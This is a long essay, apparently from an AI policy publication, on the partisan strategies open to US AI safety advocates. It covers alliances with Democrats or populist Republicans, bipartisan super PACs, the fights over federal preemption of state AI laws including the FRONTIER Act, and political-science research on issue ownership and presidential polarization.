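- Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 as governor of California and signed a weaker law the next year.

Another commenter doubted that AI would decide many primary votes, because voters' top issues were familiar ones such as the economy and immigration. Herd answered that opinion can shift suddenly, as it did before the COVID lockdowns. He also thought that even moderate public concern would change what candidates said and whom they hired, which would gradually change what they believed. That is plausible, but a president who became concerned about AI this way might drop the issue under pressure from industry.

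Schlozman's history also suggests that an alliance may form too slowly for advocates who expect dangerous AI by 2030. The main labor federation of the time was already backing Democratic presidential candidates in 1908, nearly thirty years before the alliance took hold. But labor gained something before the alliance matured, and a party may act early for a group whose help it expects to need. Senator Robert Wagner's law guaranteeing most workers the right to bargain collectively dates from 1935, the year before the unions' big campaign for Roosevelt.

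People who expect the danger even sooner have a reason to look to the right, since Trump will still be president until January 2029.

### Democrats and the left

The bluntest argument for choosing the Democrats, found mainly in comments on internet forums, is that a cause can win over only one of the two parties, and a cause that needs government action should choose the party more comfortable with government. Other commenters have objected that both parties want to contain China. The rule is certainly too strong, since some Republicans have sponsored bills on AI risk. But advocates are asking for regulation, and many Republicans dislike regulation of any kind.

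Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer who led the left-wing branch of the advocacy group Humans First, has a better argument. He told Transformer that AI safety could never match the industry's money and influence unless it allied with "constituencies who can lend their power together". He expects the protests that draw crowds to be about jobs, children, surveillance and data centers. He thinks these problems all stem from a small group of billionaires and executives who answer to nobody, and that people worried about extinction are concerned about the same underlying problem. McCoy was describing an alliance with parts of the public, but most of the left-wing organizations that represent them already work with Democrats.

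Democratic politicians want an issue that helps them win. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, reported that the party's candidates had won that November wherever they campaigned on limits to AI. Several had promised to make companies pay more for the energy their data centers use. Chatbots that give children dangerous advice and Trump's friendships with technology executives were equally useful issues for the party. Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut said the AI industry "controls this White House". AI safety groups that joined this coalition could expect requests to help with all of these campaigns.

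Sanders is the clearest case of a politician on the left who takes catastrophic risk seriously. In February 2026 he met Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a book that superintelligence would kill everyone, at their institute in Berkeley. Ocasio-Cortez supports similar policies but doesn't share his concern about catastrophe. According to the commenter who surveyed the presidential field, she would keep her moratorium until Congress had protected workers from losing their jobs and set up reviews of AI models before release. Those reviews would serve the advocates' purpose whatever her reasons for wanting them. But she might settle for protecting workers, because someone who thinks AI is a bubble has little reason to hold out for the reviews.

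Advocates would also have to overcome distrust. Many of them have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research. A former Biden official told Politico that people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil".

### Populist Republicans

In May 2026, more than 60 of Trump's allies signed a letter, organized by Humans First, asking him to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), even officials who favored testing had backed away from government approval, so Trump's allies were asking for more than anyone in his administration would support. The signers cited bioweapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and manipulation of financial markets as reasons to treat AI as seriously as nuclear systems and aviation.

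Humans First began as an attempt to organize both the left and the right. Staff of the Center for AI Safety incorporated it in January 2026 with a separate coalition for each side, and put Amy Kremer in charge of the right. Kremer is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party protests who helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The group launched publicly in March, but in April it declared itself conservative and made Kremer its chair. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that working together had been a great idea in theory, but that left and right had different vocabularies and ways of operating.

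Republicans are about as concerned about AI as Democrats, so conservative voters are not the main obstacle. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* cites a 2025 Pew poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. In another poll, 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats wanted regulatory guardrails. But investors who oppose regulation have had much better access to Trump than the populists have. Kremer thinks someone with her record of loyalty can change his mind, and a commenter on Transformer argued that a purely left-wing movement will not move a right-wing administration. So far Trump has signed a voluntary accord with the companies, well short of the mandatory approval the letter requested.

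Few of these partners start from catastrophic risk:

- Steve Bannon, the best-known signatory, had spent more than a year warning about lost jobs.
- Kremer became involved after hearing about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults to commit crimes or kill themselves.
- Joe Allen, a former editor on Bannon's show who helped to conceive Humans First, objects to transhumanism, the belief that technology can take people beyond human limits. He has never been convinced that AI will lead to collective ruin, but he thought the warnings could support a social movement.
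- Senator Josh Hawley put the loss of paying jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, although he is now investigating existential risk as well.

The letter goes further than most of these views, but it is weak evidence of what the populist right believes independently of the AI safety movement. The Decoder lists Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI among the signatories, and both groups campaign on AI risk.

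The populists want both policy, such as protection for children and families, and allegiance in return. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that Trump should listen to religious Americans, workers and the child-safety movement. Kremer presents her cause as "America First" and attacks the technology companies that removed Trump from their platforms. An AI safety group that allied with her would have trouble persuading Democrats that it was neutral. When Humans First joined a protest against a data center in New Jersey, some progressives told the local organizer they were worried about the group's conservative ties.

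Humans First still faced suspicion on the right after it changed its label. Its critics call it a front for effective altruists. The Center for AI Safety gave it a start-up loan, which it had not repaid as of summer 2026. The Center has received more than $10.5 million from the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder. Kremer says she has taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the foundation's backer. Some business-minded conservatives liked the group even less with Kremer in charge. A leader of the industry network Leading the Future compared her to the man who led the storming of the Bastille.

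An alliance with the populist Republicans is therefore a bet that they will prevail over the investors in an argument inside their own party.

### Nowhere else to go

The main objection to any partisan alliance comes from the political scientist Paul Frymer (2010), in *Uneasy Alliances*, a book first published in 1999. He asked why party leaders so often neglected Black Americans, who were among the Democrats' most loyal voters. His answer was capture, which happens in stages:

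1. A group votes overwhelmingly for one party.
2. The other party does not want the group's votes, because courting the group would drive away other supporters.
3. The group can no longer threaten to switch sides.
4. Its own party notices, and offers attention and benefits to swing voters instead.
5. If swing voters dislike the group, the party keeps its distance from it in public.

A group becomes captured when it would have to stay with a party even if it were badly served, because the other party doesn't want it. Loyalty alone is not enough. Frymer regards a group as having chosen its side if it stays because the party serves it well, even if the other party then gives up on it because its votes seem out of reach.

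*Uneasy Alliances* opens with Bill Clinton's 1992 presidential campaign. For the first time in almost three decades, the Democratic platform did not mention redressing racial injustice. Clinton publicly attacked Sister Souljah, a little-known Black rapper, for allegedly advocating violence against white people. Twice as many white Americans knew about the attack as about his economic plan, and they approved of the attack by three to one. Black Americans disapproved by nearly the same margin, but the Republicans were not offering them an alternative.

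AI safety advocates are less likely to be captured by a party than Black voters were in 1992. A Republican candidate would lose few supporters by promising to test AI models, since most Republican voters want guardrails. Advocates also contribute mainly money, and a donor can change parties more easily than a community of voters can. But Republican leaders could still turn the advocates away to please Trump or donors in the AI industry. Republicans might also distrust donors who had spent years trying to defeat them, and Democrats, knowing this, could take those donors for granted.

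One way an allied group can discipline its party without joining the other is to support a primary challenger, since the other party's indifference doesn't matter in a primary. This fits Bawn and colleagues' view that groups have most power over nominations, and it suits advocates with money, because primaries attract few voters and little attention. Frymer counts the Christian right among the groups that have recently been in a similar position to Black voters, while Schlozman treats it as one of the two great successes of alliance with a party. Both can be right, since a group with no other party to turn to can still get a great deal if it helps to choose its own party's candidates.

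The group can also threaten not to vote or donate. Frymer mentions abstention as one of the few ways out for a captured group. The threat works only if party leaders believe it, and the argument from urgency makes it hard to believe. Advocates who say the next president may decide whether humanity survives can't easily claim they will sit out the election over a weak bill. They could more credibly withhold money from individual members of Congress in safe seats, where this wouldn't endanger the party's majority.

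### The allies' other demands

Political allies have causes of their own. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican whom some AI safety advocates see as a potential champion, cosponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. Spitfire News reports that she heavily implied the bill's real purpose was to keep children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read about LGBTQ people online. A Humans First organizer nonetheless praised her framework for AI policy. McCoy has said that he made "weird bedfellows" in the fight against the AI companies, but some progressive supporters may be less comfortable with such alliances than he is.

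Anton Leicht worries that the allies' demands will crowd out the movement's own. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, he warned that advocates were "summoning spirits" they could not control. He also argued, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a popular movement would probably end up promoting unworkable or misguided proposals. A moratorium on data centers, for example, can draw a crowd but may be poor policy for reducing catastrophic risk. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could destroy both.

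Supporters of alliance answer that existential risk already ranks last with the public and can't fall lower, and that it may reach Congress only as part of a push for other causes. That is a fair answer to the complaint about attention, but it doesn't address the bargaining in which sponsors decide which parts of a bill to give up. The parts about extinction will be the easiest to drop if the allies care mainly about something else.

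How much it matters that allies have different concerns depends on the policy. A requirement that the government approve advanced models before release could serve people who fear bioweapons, unemployment or harm to children, so allies would have their own reasons to defend it. Hawley's bill with the Democrat Mark Warner to track job losses from AI would do nothing to prevent a loss of control over AI. Nationalist Republicans willing to restrain American companies might still reject the treaty with China that a worldwide halt would require.

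## Strategies between the two

A group can take part in elections, or bargain with the people who win them, without joining a party. American campaigners against alcohol backed sympathetic politicians in both parties. Some campaigners for women's suffrage opposed whichever party was in power. Other advocates would rather bargain with the government of the day, and two fights over state AI laws in 2025 and 2026 show how hard that is.

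### Backing friends in both parties

The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 and wanted to end the sale of alcohol. The older Prohibition Party ran its own candidates, who almost always lost. The League instead told its supporters, whom it reached mainly through Protestant churches, to vote for any Republican or Democrat who would vote "dry", or against alcohol. It supported these candidates whatever their views on other issues, such as tariffs, and even if they drank.

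A minority could win this way because many races were close. If Republicans and Democrats can each count on 47% of a district's voters, the other 6% pick the winner whenever they vote together. In 1905, after Ohio's Republican governor, Myron Herrick, weakened a bill that let neighborhoods vote to close their saloons, the League campaigned for his Democratic opponent. Herrick lost, although most other Republicans on the statewide ballot won. When the House approved the Prohibition amendment in December 1917, 141 Democrats and 137 Republicans voted for it.

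Support from both parties carried Prohibition, a far-reaching demand, through both chambers of Congress with two-thirds majorities, the share needed to override a veto. Even so, the country repealed it in 1933.

Public First is the closest AI counterpart. It is led by two former members of the House, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah. It has separate super PACs for the two parties, so a Republican in a primary can accept help from a Republican group with Republican staff and messages. Donors who dislike one party can also fund work in the other.

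The League had voters who would switch sides, while Public First mainly has money, much of it from one AI company. Anthropic gave $20 million, two-fifths of the roughly $50 million that Public First's founders first hoped to raise. Anthropic would have to obey many of the rules that the network wants, but so would its competitors, and smaller ones might find compliance harder to afford. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, had already accused the company in October 2025 of frightening people to get regulation that suited it.

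Anthropic's condition that its gift not influence federal elections only partly addresses the suspicion. Money for lobbying frees other donors' money for campaigns, and an ad about a bill can pressure a politician without mentioning an election. Telecomlive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz* describes an ad that asked New Jersey voters to tell Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, to oppose a bill blocking state protections against AI scams. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on the same bills, so a lawmaker who turns down his lobbyists may worry about his super PACs.

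The League faced similar rumors that John D. Rockefeller and his son had given it many millions of dollars. The son eventually put the figure at about $350,000. The League could survive the rumors because thousands of congregations also gave, and any politician could see them. Public First has no comparable base of visible supporters, and its unnamed donors make the problem worse.

Spending by one side also draws spending from the other. AI-focused super PACs had spent $43.3 million on congressional races by mid-July 2026, according to WYSU (2026). Anton Leicht, the Carnegie Endowment fellow who warned against building a popular AI safety movement, thinks that Public First and the industry's Leading the Future spend in the same districts because each wants to deny the other a win. In *The Flood*, he reports that some candidates have reacted by avoiding AI altogether. The League had a different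 aim, which was to make politicians afraid of taking the wrong side.

### Punishing the party in power

In 1914, Democrats controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress but had not passed a constitutional amendment giving women the vote. Alice Paul had campaigned in Britain with suffragettes who opposed every candidate of the governing party, regardless of the candidate's views. Her group, the Congressional Union, broke with the much larger National American Woman Suffrage Association and adopted the suffragettes' strategy in the United States. In the nine western states where women could already vote, it asked them to vote against all Democrats, including those who supported suffrage.

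Paul reasoned that the Democrats' leaders could get the amendment moving if they wanted to. She thought a friendly Democrat who could not persuade them was of little use, and that his defeat might persuade them. The National Association thought it foolish to defeat friends. The amendment needed two-thirds of each chamber, and therefore votes from both parties. An American president also cannot command his party's legislators as a British prime minister usually can, and many southern Democrats would have opposed the amendment whatever their leaders wanted.

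The election results gave limited support to Paul's strategy. Democrats lost seats in 1914, but they also lost seats in states where women could not vote. In 1916 her organization campaigned against President Woodrow Wilson, who still won 10 of the 12 states where women could vote for president. From January 1917 her followers picketed the White House, and many went to jail, where some began hunger strikes.

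Historians generally credit the National Association, under Carrie Chapman Catt, with building the majority. It won the vote in more states, above all New York in 1917, so more members of Congress had to answer to women voters. It also courted Wilson patiently, and he endorsed the amendment in January 1918. Historians credit Paul with forcing the federal amendment back onto the agenda when the Association was putting most of its effort into the states, and with making Wilson's delay embarrassing. Some add that her militancy made Catt look reasonable by comparison, which is plausible but hard to measure. Historians give more credit to Paul's publicity and pickets than to her election campaigns.

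After the suffrage amendment fell two votes short in the Senate in October 1918, the nonpartisan Association campaigned against four senators who had opposed it. A Republican, John Weeks of Massachusetts, and a Democrat, Willard Saulsbury of Delaware, lost their seats. By targeting individual opponents in both parties, the Association avoided harming its supporters in either.

AI safety advocates who followed Paul's rule in the 2026 midterms would have had to oppose every Republican, including Jay Obernolte and Nathaniel Moran, who have worked with Democrats on AI risk. It's less clear whom they should punish from January 2027, when the parties will share power. The rule is also neutral only over a long period, because a group that follows it looks just like an ally of the opposition until the government changes hands.

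The rule makes more sense in a state with a trifecta, where voters know whom to blame if an AI bill fails.

### Bargaining with whoever governs

Leicht would rather offer the people in power something they want. In October 2025, those people were what he calls the "tech right", the technology investors and executives around Trump, including Sacks. They wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht suggested that safety advocates agree to this in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced AI systems.

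Leicht was building on a proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. Ball's *Be It Enacted*, published in Hyperdimensional, proposed permanent federal transparency rules for advanced AI, along with limits on state laws that would expire after three years. Leicht thought this gave the safety side too little, since much of it repeated SB 53, the California law that already requires the largest developers to publish safety plans. He wanted at least light testing of models before release, or basic rules for the companies that build them. In return, advocates would not add demands about other AI harms to the bill.

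He urged safety advocates to make a deal soon, while the debate was still largely between them and the industry. As voters paid more attention to AI, he expected jobs and child safety to dominate the debate, leaving safety advocates as junior partners whose demands would be easy to drop.

He wanted the negotiations to begin in private. Groups with commitments to unions or child-safety campaigners could voice mild reservations in public while telling congressional offices they would not fight the deal. That might help a bill pass, but partners who found out would have good reason not to trust those groups again.

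A week later, in *The Devil You Know*, Leicht warned advocates not to help Republican populists drive out the tech right. Its investors brought Trump expertise and money but few voters, so their influence would probably shrink as AI became a bigger issue. He expected their replacements to understand the technology less, restrict American AI exports and slow the spread of AI through the economy in ways that would eventually hurt workers. The safety bill that the Republican Josh Hawley had introduced with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal did not reassure him, because a senator risks little by introducing a bill that is unlikely to pass and might behave differently in power.

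Advocates who want to slow AI down or keep advanced chips from China may welcome some of these outcomes. Leicht acknowledged that his case was weakest for people who think slower deployment would make AI safer. On chips, he answered that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had its own influence with Trump and would keep it even if the tech right left. That looks right so far. When Nvidia's chief executive lost his job in a scandal in November 2026, Trump lobbied the board directly and it reinstated him, according to Lau and colleagues.

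A harder problem is that the tech right might not have been able to keep its side of a bargain. Three months before Leicht's proposal, it had failed to get preemption through a Congress that its own party controlled.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Opponents of this moratorium had little else in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's list of them included unions, trial lawyers, California's privacy regulator and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Seventeen Republican governors also objected, since the moratorium would have limited their states too.

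Each group could oppose the moratorium for its own reasons, and the committee published a collection of statements titled *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons*. Groups that worry about catastrophic risk often gave other reasons in public. Encode, a youth-led group that had backed California's SB 1047, wrote about deepfake pornography and scams. In a statement published by Common Sense Media, Carson spoke about transparency requirements, young people online and protections for artists.

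Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee briefly agreed to a compromise with her fellow Republican Ted Cruz that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted some laws that protect children and performers. After other opponents objected, she abandoned the compromise and moved to strike the whole provision. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

The margin overstates how united the senators were. Even Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Leicht thinks the tech right had also stopped fighting because the issue had become prominent and defeat seemed likely. The vote therefore shows that a broad coalition could make preemption too politically damaging to defend, but not that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

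Still, the defeat gave opponents of preemption bargaining power. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out that Republicans who wanted to pass preemption through an ordinary bill would now need votes from at least seven Democratic senators, and would have to offer them real federal AI policy in return.

### The Trahan–Obernolte draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, who had been on opposite sides of the moratorium fight, offered such a trade in a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more Democrats and two more Republicans supported the draft, and the sponsors wrote that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties" (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

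The safety rules applied to AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. According to the Washington Examiner, these developers would have had to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report accidents to the federal government and accept inspections by licensed outside auditors. Each violation could have cost them $1 million. The draft also gave $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government office that tests AI models. In exchange, states would have lost the power for three years to enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

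*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) gives the most careful explanation of why a safety advocate might refuse this. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI who calls himself "an AI safety guy", thought the draft contained the best federal framework yet proposed. Illinois, for example, had passed a law requiring audits, but the companies would choose and pay the auditors, who would then compete by being lenient. A federal agency could write rules against conflicts of interest and take away bad auditors' licenses. California's law allowed Elon Musk's xAI to comply with a vague safety plan, whereas the Commerce Department could have set a minimum standard.

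Bullock still concluded that the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would override too many state laws. Courts would probably consider a law's practical effect, not just its stated subject. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states regulate. Similarly, if a company could make a chatbot safe for children only by retraining it, a court might treat a child-safety law as a rule about development. Demand Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, made a similar argument, noting that the companies themselves say most safety work happens during training.

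Bullock was even more concerned about laws that states had not yet written. AI systems will probably be more dangerous in 2028 than in 2026, and states have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A decent federal law might therefore stay in place long after it became inadequate, with states unable to add to it. He thought most safety advocates would support the draft or stay neutral if it replaced only the state laws on catastrophic risk.

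Other safety groups put less weight on the federal rules. Carson said the draft turned the current floor under state AI laws into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the audits and appreciated the attempt, but wanted states to keep leading. Trahan replied that she had taken the toughest state laws and made them national. She told MASSterList, a Massachusetts political newsletter, that states could help enforce them because people feared the Trump administration would not.

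### Leicht's complaint

Leicht admitted that he liked the draft and that it would probably never have passed. He objected to how safety groups had fought it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran one advertisement that set headlines about a suicide and a school shooting to "Amazing Grace", and another that used footage of 1960s civil rights marches and accused Trahan of siding with "AI oligarchs". Neither discussed the rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht feared that the next politician who cared about safety, but disagreed with the movement about something else, would expect the same treatment and keep quiet.

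The MASSterList columnist also thought the advertisements would alienate an ally, and noted that Carson had been much milder in a Boston Globe article, where he conceded that the draft would leave many state laws alone and that Trahan was right to seek federal standards. Carson's group described its aim as "mobilizing a broad coalition" (MacKenzie, *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*). Advertisements about children and civil rights serve that aim better than a discussion of auditors' licenses.

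On May 21, two weeks before the draft appeared, the Future of Life Institute and Encode signed a letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), that asked Trahan to reject "any deal that would preempt state AI laws". More than forty other groups also signed, including a teachers' union, Greenpeace USA and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation. The letter's examples were about deepfakes, social media and children. This supports Leicht's claim that the coalition left its safety members no room to trade. But negotiators often refuse everything in public to get a better offer.

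Opposition to the draft extended beyond progressives. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to Congress against it on June 16. They included Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose AI safety bill had died after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### From blocking to lawmaking

The campaign may have scared other lawmakers away, but the sponsors kept going. On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Trahan and Obernolte introduced its catastrophic-risk rules as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with much narrower preemption. After the midterms, Trahan proposed narrowing the preemption further.

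| Version | State laws it would override | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, for three years | Regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws such as civil rights law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | Also protect minors, and regulate development in other ways |
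| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Laws less protective than the federal rules | Keep or pass stricter laws |

The FRONTIER Act was close to the trade Bullock had said he would accept. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had signed the May letter, called it "meaningfully better" than the draft and praised the sponsors for listening. Americans for Responsible Innovation was also appreciative but objected that companies would still decide for themselves whether to release a high-risk model. In August, a policy manager at the Alliance for Secure AI argued in Fortune (2026) that Congress needed a federal framework.

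It's hard to say how much of the improvement the opposition caused. The sponsors had published a draft to get comments, and Trahan's office had told critics it might fix some of the problems. But the groups that waited now have a better offer, which counts against Leicht's 2025 prediction that advocates would have less room for a deal after the midterms.

They do not have a law. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Obernolte said in September that the House might vote in December on a package including the FRONTIER Act. But by the end of November, he had not accepted Trahan's changes from that month. Those changes may also remove the reason for a trade. Companies want preemption so that they can follow one set of rules, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) asks whether a federal floor would leave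 them with the same patchwork of state laws. If it would, Republicans who support the industry gain little by voting for the bill, and it cannot pass the Senate without Republican votes.

The coalition that has blocked preemption may also split, since neither its child-safety groups nor its AI safety groups have promised to turn down a good offer. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump administration officials were sounding out a different bargain, offering online safety rules for children and protections against digital imitation in exchange for preemption. Blackburn's short-lived 2025 compromise was similar. Child-safety groups could accept such an offer and get much of what they want, while the rules on catastrophic risk disappeared. AI safety groups could likewise leave their partners without the rules they want by accepting a deal like the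 June draft.

However, the coalition's members only have to stop opposing a law, not agree on all of it, and the FRONTIER Act makes that easier by leaving most of the other groups' state laws alone. A different set of supporters could then pass it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. This strategy would work for modest rules that the companies can accept, but not for a ban on superintelligence or for letting the government decide which models companies may release, because the companies would fight those and a teachers' union that only stayed neutral would not help much.

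### A group for every camp

Leicht's remedy is many more safety groups, with different funders and politics. He argued for more variety as early as February 2025, but *The Flood*, published in July 2026, gives a new reason for urgency. Employees of the leading AI companies are about to become very rich as their employers go public, and many will want to spend money on AI policy. Leicht fears they will find only a handful of groups, all committed to the same coalition.

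Leicht wants each group to speak to politicians whom the others can't reach. An unconventional Republican might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A moderate who likes technology might support narrow rules for the most advanced systems while avoiding the usual advocates of regulation. A left-wing populist might welcome warnings about catastrophe but refuse to meet anyone with ties to an AI company. He thinks a bill will get through the Senate only if all these politicians can explain it to their own voters. Opponents would also find it harder to attack a dozen unrelated groups than one network.

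According to Leicht, supporters of the existing network reply that Democrats will be the ones to regulate technology and cannot do it against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. These supporters conclude that advocates should put their money into one coalition that can win. Leicht takes this argument seriously but doubts that extra money achieves much once both sides are spending heavily in the same races. He would rather use it to get more politicians interested in the issue.

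Donors would lose control under Leicht's plan, because experienced political operatives will not take orders from them about tactics. The new groups would also sometimes fight one another in Congress. Leicht thinks this is acceptable because nobody yet knows which safety policies are best. But if five safety groups ask a senator for five different things, the senator can easily choose the weakest and claim to have listened.

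The groups would also have to actually be separate. Critics call Humans First a front for effective altruists even though a conservative runs it. Ten new groups funded by employees of the same few AI companies would invite the same accusation, even if the groups disagreed about nearly everything.

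## Does ownership by one party make the other oppose?

Leicht wants many kinds of safety groups because he thinks politicians judge an idea partly by who is behind it. Strict nonpartisans go further and claim that if voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, Republicans will fight it whatever a bill contains. Research on Congress gives this claim some support, but most of it is about policies a president has championed, so it is weaker evidence about what happens when an advocacy group endorses a candidate.

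### What owning an issue means

John Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, held that a party owns an issue if it has a reputation for "being better able than other parties" to handle it. He added that a party which stresses a problem in its campaign also shows voters that it is committed to solving it. Van der Brug (2017), in *Issue Ownership*, points out that a reputation for competence is different from a reputation for commitment. Many European voters link Green parties with the environment without thinking them especially competent to deal with it. Democrats who talked constantly about AI risk could likewise become linked with the issue without being thought especially competent to handle it.

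A party's reputation on an issue does not determine what the other party will do. Petrocik expected candidates to campaign on the issues where they had an advantage, so a rival would mostly talk about something else. Early studies of party platforms likewise found few direct clashes between opposing policies. Van der Brug reports that later researchers found parties often address each other's issues and sometimes try to steal them. George W. Bush did this with education, an issue on which voters had usually trusted Democrats more. He campaigned on school standards in 2000, and his education law later passed with large majorities of both parties.

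When one party owns an issue, a rival can ignore it, copy the owner's policy or oppose that policy. Its choice depends partly on how much people already disagree. Political scientists call an issue a valence issue if nearly everyone wants the same result, and a position issue if people want the government to do different things. Van der Brug argues that the distinction depends on how specific the question is. Everyone wants less crime, but the left and right disagree about whether to rely on punishment or social work.

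AI safety works the same way. No party wants terrorists to build bioweapons with AI, so when a politician promises to prevent it, rivals can make the same promise. But they may oppose a politician who wants the government to approve every advanced model before release, even if neither party owns the issue.

### Denying the other side a win

Frances Lee argues that the party out of the White House may oppose a policy it could otherwise accept, because a success for the president can hurt that party. Yglesias and Bazelon, who used her research in their account of the "secret" Congress, give the same reason. Lee's *Dividers, not uniters* (2008) traces this incentive to the president's role as a highly visible party leader.

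In *Insecure Majorities*, Lee (2016) argues that this incentive is stronger when either party could win the next election. Between 1933 and 1981, Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress for all but four years. Republicans had little hope of winning a majority, so they gave up little by cooperating to get some influence over laws. Control of the Senate changed seven times between 1980 and 2016. A minority party that expects to win soon has more to gain by making the majority look bad, and voting for the majority's bills weakens its own case.

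Lee admits that she has no "smoking gun", because a senator who votes against a bill out of conviction leaves the same record as one who does it to hurt the president. She relies on several kinds of evidence. For example, some members and staffers frankly told her or others that they sought confrontation to win elections.

Lee's theory is about credit, which is different from ownership. A party can want to deny its rival a success even on an issue that voters associate with neither party, and it can leave a rival's favorite issue alone if no major success is at stake. Nonpartisans who cite Lee should therefore worry more about which party would get the credit for a law than about which party talks most about AI safety.

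### When a president takes up an issue

Lee tested the theory on Senate votes from 1981 to 2004. She compared votes on items from presidents' agendas with votes on other items, controlling for subject because presidents often pick subjects, such as taxes, that would divide the parties anyway. She also analyzed ideologically divisive issues separately from the rest. The parties were consistently further apart on the presidents' items.

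The clearest results come from issues on which liberals and conservatives had no established positions. According to Mother Jones' *Polarization and Presidents* (2010), 39% of these issues ended in party-line votes in the Senate, compared with 56% when the president had taken a position. Researchers usually count a vote as party-line if most Democrats vote one way and most Republicans the other, so these votes could still include many defectors.

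Mother Jones also asked whether the cause might run the other way, with polarized parties pushing presidents to take more public positions. That could help explain why presidential initiatives grew from about 15% of Senate votes in the early 1980s to 25% by the time of the article. It explains the jump from 39% to 56% less convincingly, although presidents may have chosen issues their opponents already disliked for reasons Lee's categories missed.

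Baker (2016), in *Why talking won't help presidents win bipartisan support*, examined more than 6,000 House votes between 1971 and 2010 and identified each president's priorities from the latest State of the Union speech. He compared members of the two parties whose voting records were otherwise identical. Members of the opposition party were about 6% less likely to support the president's priorities. The gap between the parties was about 12% larger on the issues presidents gave the most attention than on those they gave the least.

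An AI safety bill will need at least four Republican votes to pass the Senate. If the fourth senator is undecided, an effect of 6% could determine whether the bill passes, though it won't make a popular bill hopeless.

Baker found that the effect stayed roughly constant over 40 years. This is somewhat at odds with Lee's argument, since the House became competitive only in 1994. Baker's explanation in *Delayed Gratification* is that competing for the White House gives parties a reason to disagree about a president's agenda, whatever it contains. Both parties won presidential elections throughout the period he studied.

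These studies support Green-Lowe's complaint about the Biden order much better than they support a general rule against endorsements. Biden was the kind of champion Lee describes, but a House candidate who accepts help from an AI safety super PAC is far less visible, and few voters would treat that candidate's bill as a victory for a whole party.

### A Republican idea that Republicans abandoned

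The best-known example of a party turning against its own policy is the individual mandate, which requires people to buy health insurance or pay a penalty. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, proposed it in 1989. Its health expert, Stuart Butler, compared it to state laws that make drivers carry insurance. In 1993, Senator John Chafee put a mandate into the Republican alternative to President Clinton's health bill. Eighteen Republicans co-sponsored the alternative, including Bob Dole, the party's leader in the Senate, according to an article by the journalist Ezra Klein excerpted on the history site Bunk.

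Mitt Romney, the Republican governor of Massachusetts, signed a mandate into law in 2006. Barack Obama campaigned against one in the 2008 Democratic primaries but accepted it as president. In December 2009, every Senate Republican who voted supported a formal objection that the mandate was unconstitutional. They included Orrin Hatch and Chuck Grassley, who had co-sponsored Chafee's bill. No Republican in either chamber voted for the final law, the Affordable Care Act.

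In *Why the Supreme Court Might Rule Against the Individual Mandate*, Klein called this an "official and unanimous stand" and thought it had helped Republican-appointed judges feel comfortable with a legal argument that few people had taken seriously. He explained the reversal as motivated reasoning, in which Republicans who wanted to deny Obama a victory persuaded themselves that their earlier opinions had been wrong.

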